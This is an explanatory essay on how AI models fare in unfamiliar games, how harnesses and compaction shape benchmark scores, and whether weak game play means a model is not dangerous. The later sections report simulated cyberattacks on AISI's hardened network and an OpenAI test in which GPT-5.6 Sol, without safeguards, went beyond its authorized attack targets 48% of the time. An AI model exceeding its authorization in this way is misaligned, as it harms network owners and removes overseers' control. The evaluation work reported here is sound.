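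Even if Anthropic trained on similar puzzles, Opus 5 may have learned something more general from them. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 of their public games. Its score on the private games, whose rules had not appeared in training, rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also improved by an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside tests of discovery, such as deciphering invented codes. These gains are small, but they are larger than memorizing the 22 games could produce.

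### Video games made for people

Julian Togelius of New York University has made the broadest case against the idea that models can learn new games. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes a paper by Togelius and colleagues, according to which a language model faced with an unfamiliar game will meet "almost certain failure". NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarizes the reasoning, which covers three kinds of AI:

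- Programs that learn one game through millions of attempts become experts in that game alone. A change in the colors on the screen can be enough to make them fail.
- Programs that plan by simulating future moves need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide.
- Language models learn mostly from text and have seen few sequences of game states and actions. Where they succeed, they often rely on software built for that particular game.

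According to the paper, the same models program so well because programming resembles a game with clear rules and goals and quick feedback from tests, and because developers have trained them on it extensively.

Several tests supported this view when they came out. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), co-authored by Togelius, uses simple arcade-style games written in a special description language, so researchers can keep producing new ones. The models saw each scene as text characters, so trouble reading images can't explain their basic errors about space and planning. "They absolutely suck. All of them," Togelius said of language models' performance on an updated game benchmark, as quoted in NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*

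*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventures from the company Infocom, some of which take a person more than 30 hours. As the record of a game grew longer, models acted as if they had picked up objects that they hadn't, or walked in circles. These adventures date mostly from the 1980s and have published solutions, so they test long-term consistency better than they test learning.

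"Almost certain failure" is no longer true of unfamiliar games in general. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are new to the models, and the best model scores 79% on them with the standard harness, which contains no help for any particular game. According to NYU's summary, closing the gap would probably take entirely new architectures, but later language models were enough for small puzzle games. The verdict on the updated benchmark and the results of *GVGAI-LLM* and *TextQuests* cover models from before this jump, so they are weak evidence of how Astra or Fable 5.2 would do in those games.

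*claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* offers some newer evidence from a ten-room text adventure, which its developer created in April 2026 as a private test. The player has to find three keys and get past a room that rotates when someone turns a crank in the room next door. In August, Opus 5 became the first model to solve the game, using the developer's own harness. One success in a ten-room game doesn't settle how models would handle a new adventure as long as Infocom's, but no published solution could have helped Opus 5.

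Togelius and colleagues also propose a much harder test, and that part of their argument still holds. A model would have to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store without previous training on them, after no more playing time than a person needs. *AI GameStore* (2026) comes closest to this, with 100 games adapted from those two stores. In February, the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of them. Today's models would probably do better, given the large gains on ARC-AGI-3 since then, but we can't infer from those gains how much better. ARC-AGI-3 games are short, wait for the player and always respond in the same way to the same action, while many commercial games are long, run in real time and let players choose their own goals.

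The best evidence on long, unfamiliar games is still Hu's experiment with Claude Fable 5 and a fan-made Pokémon game. In 2,000 turns, the model made progress that would take a human at most an hour. At that pace, a 30-hour game would take it at least 60,000 turns.

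## How much of the failure comes from the software around the model?

In July 2026, OpenAI staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the small grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, since the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed and the card game Slay the Spire. OpenAI says they read through its attempts and traced much of the model's confusion to two features of the test's harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but without the reasoning behind them it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most about 42 frames. Over a few hundred actions, it would no longer include the early levels,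 which introduce the rules.

OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings from its products, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that uses compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the second level, Sol finished all six levels.

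The drop in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation, because a model that has to reconstruct its plan before every move writes more than one whose plan stays in its context.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the private ones. On the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, so its 38.3% probably overstates what it would score on the private set.

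### One model, two harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the private games with two harnesses, the standard one and the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
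|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher at no reasoning effort than at maximum effort on the standard harness, and the run cost less. If the no-effort setting switches reasoning off, there was no hidden reasoning to keep, so the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% would have to come mostly from the fuller record of earlier turns. This is only an inference, because ARC Prize changed both features at once.

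One way to estimate the harness's share of the failure is to ask how many of the missing points a better harness recovers:

share = (adapted score − standard score) / (100 − standard score)

This share is 96% (35.9/37.3) for Astra at maximum effort and 29% (25/86.7) for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The two results come from different sets of games, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the share varies between models. With memory intact, Sol still failed most of its test, while Astra failed almost none. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

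These differences make it easy to compare the wrong numbers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score, which many reports compared with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this compares two harnesses as well as two models, and that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's list of results can mislead in the same way, because it gives one score per model without naming the harness. For example, it shows 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% on the standard harness.

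### Should every model get the same harness?

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. If developers can design the harness, the score partly reflects their intelligence. To show an extreme case of this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that future general systems won't need outside help designed for a particular task, and that giving every model the same minimal interface also makes different companies' models comparable.

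OpenAI replies that no test measures a model alone. It says its models are trained to use their earlier reasoning and to continue from summaries, and that they do both in ChatGPT and Codex. If a test removes the earlier reasoning and the summaries, it measures a setup that OpenAI's customers are unlikely to use.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this. In the statement reported by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that are open to every customer. He said that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he can accept if the settings and costs are public. ARC Prize's testing policy now allows both kinds of result, with separate labels, and by default gives models no extra tools such as code execution.

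The standard harness treats every model alike, but it favors models that write their plans in their visible replies, because a model loses any plan it leaves in hidden reasoning. The standard score therefore partly measures how well a model takes notes. That is a useful skill, but the adapted score is a better measure of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, since neither of OpenAI's settings contains any information about the games.

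A handmade harness is different. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the whole public set, including games the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with and without it.

ARC Prize concludes that such gains don't carry over from games the designers have seen to new ones. The example doesn't quite fit this conclusion, because tr87 was not one of the three games either. The harness's strategies seem to have suited tr87 by luck, but not bp35. Few people finished bp35, so it may also be a harder game. Either way, if a very high score on one game depends on strategies that people wrote into the harness, it is weak evidence of performance on the next.

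OpenAI's experiment shows that the format of the test made it harder for models to find a strategy and keep it. The foundation also took the result on tr87 as proof that the format did not hold models back, but that result showed only that a model with the right strategy could win.

By late summer, general-purpose harnesses had achieved results that the handmade ones had not. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level with a toolkit that developers use for ordinary products. TNW reports that Opus 5 also completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Outside developers can normally access only the public games, so these results are not directly comparable with Opus 5's official score of 30.2%.

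A strong model can also build part of the harness itself. In another ARC Prize test, Astra could run its own code. For tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and the patrols' movements. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the performance of Astra and its tools together.

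### What the harness supplied in Pokémon

The Pokémon streams differed in so many ways that nobody could tell what the model had contributed. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing every setup along five dimensions. The examples in the table are from runs and tests described earlier.

| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| State representation | Gemini got the game's memory as text, Claude a marked-up screenshot |
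| Tools | Claude could pick a tile and have the harness walk there |
| Memory | Claude kept files of notes |
| Feedback | a second copy of Gemini looked for mistakes |
| Fine-tuning | researchers trained Qwen3-8B on chess |

A map and a path-finding tool remove many small decisions. The usual method, called A*, looks for the shortest route by always extending the path with the lowest value of

f = g + h

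where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. The model only has to choose the destination. An agent that picks the right direction 99% of the time would finish a walk of 40 tiles without a wrong turn only 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰), whereas A* makes no wrong turns if the map is correct. But it can't find a route that doesn't exist yet. At Erika's gym, Claude could have the harness walk to any tile it could reach, but it first had to realize that the tree would open the way.

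The PokéAgent benchmark gives every agent the same game and the same kinds of information. Agents play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, with 15 milestones along the way. They see the screen and a few facts about their team, such as its levels and health, but receive no information about items, moving obstacles or the state of puzzles. Karten and colleagues also provide a harness with A* pathfinding, compaction, and helper agents for battles, gym puzzles and checking whether the agent has reached its goals.

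Five frontier models used this harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average human player and 18 minutes for an expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished in between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The choice of model clearly mattered even with the same harness, though two runs of the same model could also differ by a factor of three. The times include the wait for each model's answers, which favors small, quick models. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro even though it needed more actions.

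At the time, no frontier model got far without an elaborate harness, and models running in harnesses built for programming, such as Claude Code and Codex, lost track of what they were doing over thousands of decisions. Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed in June 2026 without a map or path-finding, so the best models no longer needed help that had been essential a few months earlier.

*SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts game frames, which avoids the problem of waiting times. Opus 5 took 160,021 frames to win the first badge in Pokémon Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435. At roughly 60 frames a second, Opus 5 played for 45 minutes and the record holder for 11. Kimi K3 got stuck soon after the start. A test that recorded only whether a model won the badge would have shown no difference between the other three.

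The value of helper agents is less certain than that of maps, because agents that compensate for one model's weakness can hinder a model that doesn't have it. The best evidence comes from a study of office work, *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven models 1,514 questions to answer from files, databases, documents and web pages. In one setup, a planner passed each part of the question to a specialist agent and a verifier checked the results. This raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 35 percentage points, because on its own the model often answered without looking at the data. But the three strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, lost 5 points on average. The verifier approved 87% of their wrong answers. It also rejected usable evidence, which made Astra give up on some questions.

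### A model that only picks from a list

In September 2026, a decision model called Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, completed Pokémon Red with far more help than any of the language models had. Jev receives a list of options with some facts about them, picks one, and gives a figure for its confidence. It doesn't see the screen or write text. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* describes how the developer Andrew Boyd got it through the game in under a week.

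Claude Opus 5 read the game log and changed the options or their wording whenever Jev got stuck. Viewers sent tips, and the useful ones went into the options too. Most of the 474 entries in the harness's changelog pair a failure with a correction. Jev walked into the closed entrance of one Elite Four trainer's room 53 times and used the same cave ladder 124 times in ten minutes.

Unless the harness adds what happened last time, Jev will probably make the same choice when it receives the same list again, as a language model would if it received the same context twice. One of the changes only reduced the number of decisions Jev made during a loop, by asking for one every six seconds instead of about once a second.

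Another developer, Christian Mathiesen, tried two versions of a harness for Jev. In the first, Jev chose the buttons directly and never left the starting town. In the second, the harness read the game's memory and listed the legal options for Jev to choose from. The first version's failure shows how much of the playing the harness does by listing the options. To offer "go through the north exit", it must already have identified the exit and a route to it. Jev, Opus 5, the developer and the audience therefore share the credit for Boyd's win, which is little evidence of what Jev could do in a game for which nobody had written the options.

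People may not have to write such corrections. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that improves itself. In two earlier games, it was about as efficient as a handmade one. Karten then tried it on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules no designer could build in beforehand.

### When compaction helps and when it causes loops

Compaction was one of the two settings that tripled Sol's score. In the study by Sourati and colleagues, a quite different procedure, also called compaction, made all groups of models repeat actions more often.

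| | OpenAI's test | Sourati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What compaction replaced | a history that lost its oldest messages | the full history |
| When it happened | when the history reached 175,000 tokens | after every step |
| Output tokens | a sixth as many (both settings together) | 2.3 to 3.5 times as many |
| Effect on results | from 13.3% to 38.3% (both settings together) | at most 2 points on average |

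In OpenAI's test, the model would have lost the early moves entirely without a summary, so even an imperfect one helped. In the data study, most agents still had everything in their context, so a summary could only remove information. Summaries kept the prompts to about three times their initial length instead of fourteen, but the extra call to rewrite the memory at every step raised the cost by 20% to 80%.

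Frequent rewriting also gives a fact more chances to disappear. Suppose each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping a given fact. The fact is still there 94% of the time after three rewrites, but only 36% of the time after fifty. Real losses are less regular, since a model is usually more likely to keep an important result, but the example shows why a summary every 40 moves is safer than one after each move. Loops also became more common in the earlier Qwen3-8B experiments when the harness summarized after fewer tokens.

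In 81% of the repeated actions that Sourati and colleagues found in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though, the models were checking a value that was still in their memory, so lost facts don't explain most of the repetition. One question was which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. GPT-5.5 normally answered it in five to seven calls. With compaction, it had the same answer in its memory by the ninth call but kept "verifying" it for about 300 more actions.

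On one set of business questions, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs with compaction reached 100 or more model calls, while no runs without it did. Each compaction is itself a call, which adds to the count, but doubling a run of five to seven calls would still leave it far below 100. A plausible reason is that compaction replaces the record of a calculation and its output with a short note, so the model may doubt the result and check it again. The next compaction then reduces that check to another short note.

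The effect of compaction also depends on the length of the task. On short tasks, it lowered accuracy by 8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, because there was little to compress and each rewrite could lose information. On the longest tasks, its effect on these two models was 2.5 points better than on the others, and they gave up less often.

Compaction is therefore most likely to help when a task outgrows the context window, the harness summarizes rarely, and the model has learned in training to continue from its own summaries. It is most likely to cause loops when the full history would have fit in the window, the harness rewrites it constantly, and the model tends to doubt its results. Keeping some information outside the summary reduces the damage. When the agents also had a description of the data that compaction could not change, compaction increased the share of very long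 runs by 6 percentage points instead of 9.

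## Does bad play show that a model is not dangerous?

Claude Opus 4.5 needed more than 50,000 steps to find a key card lying on the floor of an office building in a game. How strongly this suggests that the same model couldn't take over a real company's computers depends on how much the two tasks have in common.

### The argument from incompetence

The argument that bad play is reassuring is strongest for harm that an AI system would have to cause on its own, against people trying to stop it. The system would need to follow a plan over many steps, recover when a step goes wrong, and predict what defenders will do. Games require the same abilities under easier conditions, because the rules don't change and a lost game has no consequences. Models have lost track of their plans in Pokémon, failed to recover from a late delivery in Vending-Bench, and failed to act on correct predictions of another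 player's moves, so they should do even worse in the real world.

Errors add up over long tasks, which seems to make an unreliable model less dangerous, but this protection can shrink quickly as the model improves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from mistakes would complete the attack in about 3% of attempts. At 99% accuracy per step, it would do so in about 72%.

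OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber risk partly supports the premise that serious harm requires long plans. A model reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. But it also reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without help. A person could use those flaws and do the rest of the planning, in which case the model's poor planning would not prevent the harm.

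Several critics hold parts of the reassuring view. Gary Marcus, a longtime AI critic, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that "the key problem with GenAI has been reliability" and that success on software tasks is not evidence of general intelligence. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's abilities are impressive but far below what benchmarks and forecasts suggest. Both write about progress in general, so neither goes as far as the argument from games.

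On the other side, Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a forecast for the end of 2026 that already looked much too low in March. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", but warns that a simulated break-in doesn't prove AI can reliably defeat any hardened organization.

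### One model, two kinds of result

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, but it also proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory that had been open since the 1970s. A graph is a set of points joined by lines. According to the conjecture, if a graph has no line whose removal would cut off one part from another, then some collection of closed loops runs along each line exactly twice.

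Sol could also do long practical work. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that, according to OpenAI, Sol independently carried out the final stage of training for a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Yet it failed at games that people find reasonably easy. Alberto concludes from ARC Prize's analysis that Sol usually understood how a game worked but couldn't turn what it had learned into a long plan.

The proof shows that a model can score very low on games and still have exceptional ability elsewhere. That doesn't mean Sol could have managed a long attack on a defended network, because a mathematical problem stays the same while the model works on it, and a failed attempt wastes only time. The game score also depended partly on the harness, since changing two settings nearly tripled Sol's result on the public games.

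Cyberattacks are closer than games to the harm in question. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The model starts on a computer connected to the network, without login details, and has to recover the scrambled password of the administrator account that controls the research department's Windows systems.

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports the results for the newer models, which AISI published in December 2026. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired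 their own tools.

These tasks were long and involved many setbacks, so the results are strong evidence against the claim that current models can't plan or recover from errors. They are weaker evidence about the third ability in the argument, predicting other actors, because no person or AI responded to the attack, although automated protection was running. AISI had also removed the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

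The security company Irregular tested the same two generations. One of its tests, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to carry out a whole attack, adapting its plan and recovering from failures. Another, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware. The table combines the results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* with those from ARC-AGI-3 and Zero Energy.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
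|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol already succeeded at more than a quarter of CyScenarioBench, which tests the same abilities that the games seemed to show it lacked. It would therefore have been wrong to take its game score as a sign that it was harmless.

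Astra did better than Sol in every row except the last. One underlying ability could drive both the game scores and the cyber scores, but two models are too few to establish this. The descriptions of Astra's play fit the idea, since ARC-AGI-3, like security work, requires forming and testing hypotheses about an unfamiliar system. But even if the two tests were unrelated, the same model would do better on both about half the time. The chance is higher when one model is newer, because newer models tend to be better at most things. OpenAI might also have trained Astra separately on puzzles and on security work.

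GPT-6.2 Astra is a third model that fits the pattern, with a slightly higher game score and much faster break-ins, but it comes from the same company and is newer still. A more useful comparison would be with a model whose game score is higher or lower than its age or other abilities would suggest. Claude Opus 5, for example, came out in the same month as Sol and scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. If it failed Zero Energy just as Sol did, the link between game scores and break-ins would look weaker.

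Danger also depends on what a model tends to do with its abilities. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they were authorized to attack. Without its production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, the better game player, never did.

### When a low score reflects the test

A test score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a good result from the model. This includes choosing a suitable harness, allowing enough tokens and attempts, and fixing technical faults unrelated to the ability being tested. A model that fails a test may therefore still be able to do the task with a better setup.

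AISI treats its Zero Energy results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve those results. Sol's failures leave its ability uncertain for the same reason, and because chance affects the outcome of each attempt. Even twelve failures in twelve attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%, since a model with that rate would fail all twelve about 5% of the time.

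Loops are one kind of failure that better elicitation might remove. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) reports on tests by government institutes from several countries. In the cyber tests, two open models, called E and F, had to find a hidden piece of text in each hacking puzzle. The puzzles came from Intercode, which has 79, and Cybench, which has 40 harder ones. The models attempted each puzzle ten times.

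The researchers counted an action as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with identical input for at least three turns in a row. This happened in 12.4% of Model F's samples and 28.9% of Model E's. Model E's reasoning also tended to stall. In 55.3% of its samples, two consecutive reasoning steps were more than 75% alike on a standard measure of overlap, compared with 3.6% for Model F. One agent announced that it was giving up because the system didn't respond, then repeated the announcement word for word on the next turn.

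When a looping run uses up its budget, the test records a failure, even if the model was one command away from the answer. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could use a different harness that blocks repeated calls, restarts stuck runs or has a second model choose the next step.

Model E solved about 10.5% of the Cybench puzzles. Suppose that 28.9% of its runs contained a loop and that all of those runs failed. If they had instead succeeded as often as the other runs, the score would have been about 15% (10.5/0.711). If they had all succeeded, it would have been about 39%. The second case is very unlikely, since hard puzzles probably cause many of the loops, but the calculation shows how wide the uncertainty can be.

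Simple changes to the setup didn't help. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no further successes. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help either. On Intercode, a higher temperature made Model E try more varied commands, but its score fell by about 39%. Nobody tried a harness designed to remove loops. Earlier experiments suggest that the gain from one could be small or large. Training Qwen3-8B out of its loops barely raised its success rate, while the two changed settings greatly improved Sol's play.

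Some failures had little to do with the models. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as unavailable files or tools, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Most puzzles with such faults could still be solved, and a stronger model might have worked around the faults, but the scores probably understate what these two models could do.

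### Measuring long tasks directly

A more direct way to find out whether models can carry out long plans is to give them long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, does this mainly with software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simple form, the probability of success is

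P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that h measures the difficulty of a task and not how long the agent works on it.

Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model METR had added by May 2026, had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours. Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. Those figures imply β is about 1, so the model should succeed at about 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The 20% figure is uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

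The human times add to the uncertainty, because METR (2026) measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

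Marcus objects that "50% is a low bar". For someone who wants to hand work over to an agent, it is. An attacker who can try again may need only one success. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but real attempts aren't independent. On tasks that took people about 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition helps only with the mixed third, so it would let the model solve about two-thirds of these tasks at most.

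It also helps only if failures have few consequences. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks involve no other agents and that few of them punish mistakes. In a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the attack. Zero Energy lacked human defenders too. So the best evidence of long-range ability is of little use for judging whether a model could outwit people who are looking for it. Games such as poker and Werewolf can add evidence that METR's tasks can't, because they involve opponents.

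Models also do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam calculates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for unclear requests and faulty tools. But they are improving on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run the models.

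*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including those two, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. But that standard is a poor guide to danger, because a hacking tool that failed half the time would still be alarming, even though an employee with the same failure rate would soon be fired.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its update gives the overall finding: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). But the gains are uneven. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Such poor judgment could limit an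 AI system pursuing a vague goal of its own, but it would matter less for breaking into a network, where the system can check whether a password works.

AISI has applied the same method to cyberattacks alone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. The horizon grows almost sixfold in a year at the faster rate and less than threefold at the slower one. For the February estimate, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million.

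### What would make a game result informative

A game result would say more about danger if researchers knew how closely scores on that game follow success at the dangerous task. They would need many models, and they would have to allow for the fact that newer models do better at almost everything. One way to do this is with a partial correlation. If r is the correlation between game and cyber scores, and a and b are their correlations with the models' release dates, the part that the dates don't explain is

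(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose r is 0.85, which looks like a strong link, and a and b are both 0.9. The partial correlation is then only 0.21, so a game score would add little to what one could guess about a model's hacking ability from its release date. A high partial correlation would make the game useful, especially if it tested something the cyber tests leave out, such as deceiving an opponent.

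Testers would also need to elicit the model's abilities equally well in the game and the dangerous task. If a model plays with a harness that discards its reasoning, then attacks a network with one that keeps it, the game will seem harder for the model than it is. METR's procedure would suit games too. METR first tries out harnesses on a small set of tasks and fixes spurious failures, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate set and checks whether it had enough tokens. Testers could also take the runs that ended in loops and repeat them with a harness that blocks repeated actions. If the score hardly changed, they could be more confident that the model lacked the ability.

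Finally, the result would have to be recent. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest 50% time horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. The next month, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was new in July, failed it, but GPT-6 Astra solved it when it came out in September.

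## Is a confused model a danger in itself?

A model can do harm without carrying out a long plan. An agent that misreads an instruction can send the wrong email, delete the wrong file or spend money by mistake. Some researchers expect most failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents rather than a machine scheming toward its own goals.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called this the hot mess theory. The classic worry is a superintelligent AI that pursues one wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Sohl-Dickstein calls such behavior supercoherent and points out that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, change their goals and undermine their own efforts. In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, one group ranked animals, humans, AI models and organizations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The smarter an entity seemed to the first group, the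 less coherent it tended to seem to the second. But these rankings are only impressions, and a large company may look incoherent simply because it does many things at once.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

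Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that outputs 8 and 12 equally often averages 10, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 4. Both have a squared error of 4, but only the second is incoherent. A third model that outputs 10 half the time and 12 the other half has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

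The experiments in summer 2025 tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, tried to fix bugs in real software, and responded to questions about AI safety. For the programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and compared that with a perfect result. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

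The most robust finding is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence, except for Claude Sonnet 4.

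The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend is noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point before they could reach it reliably.

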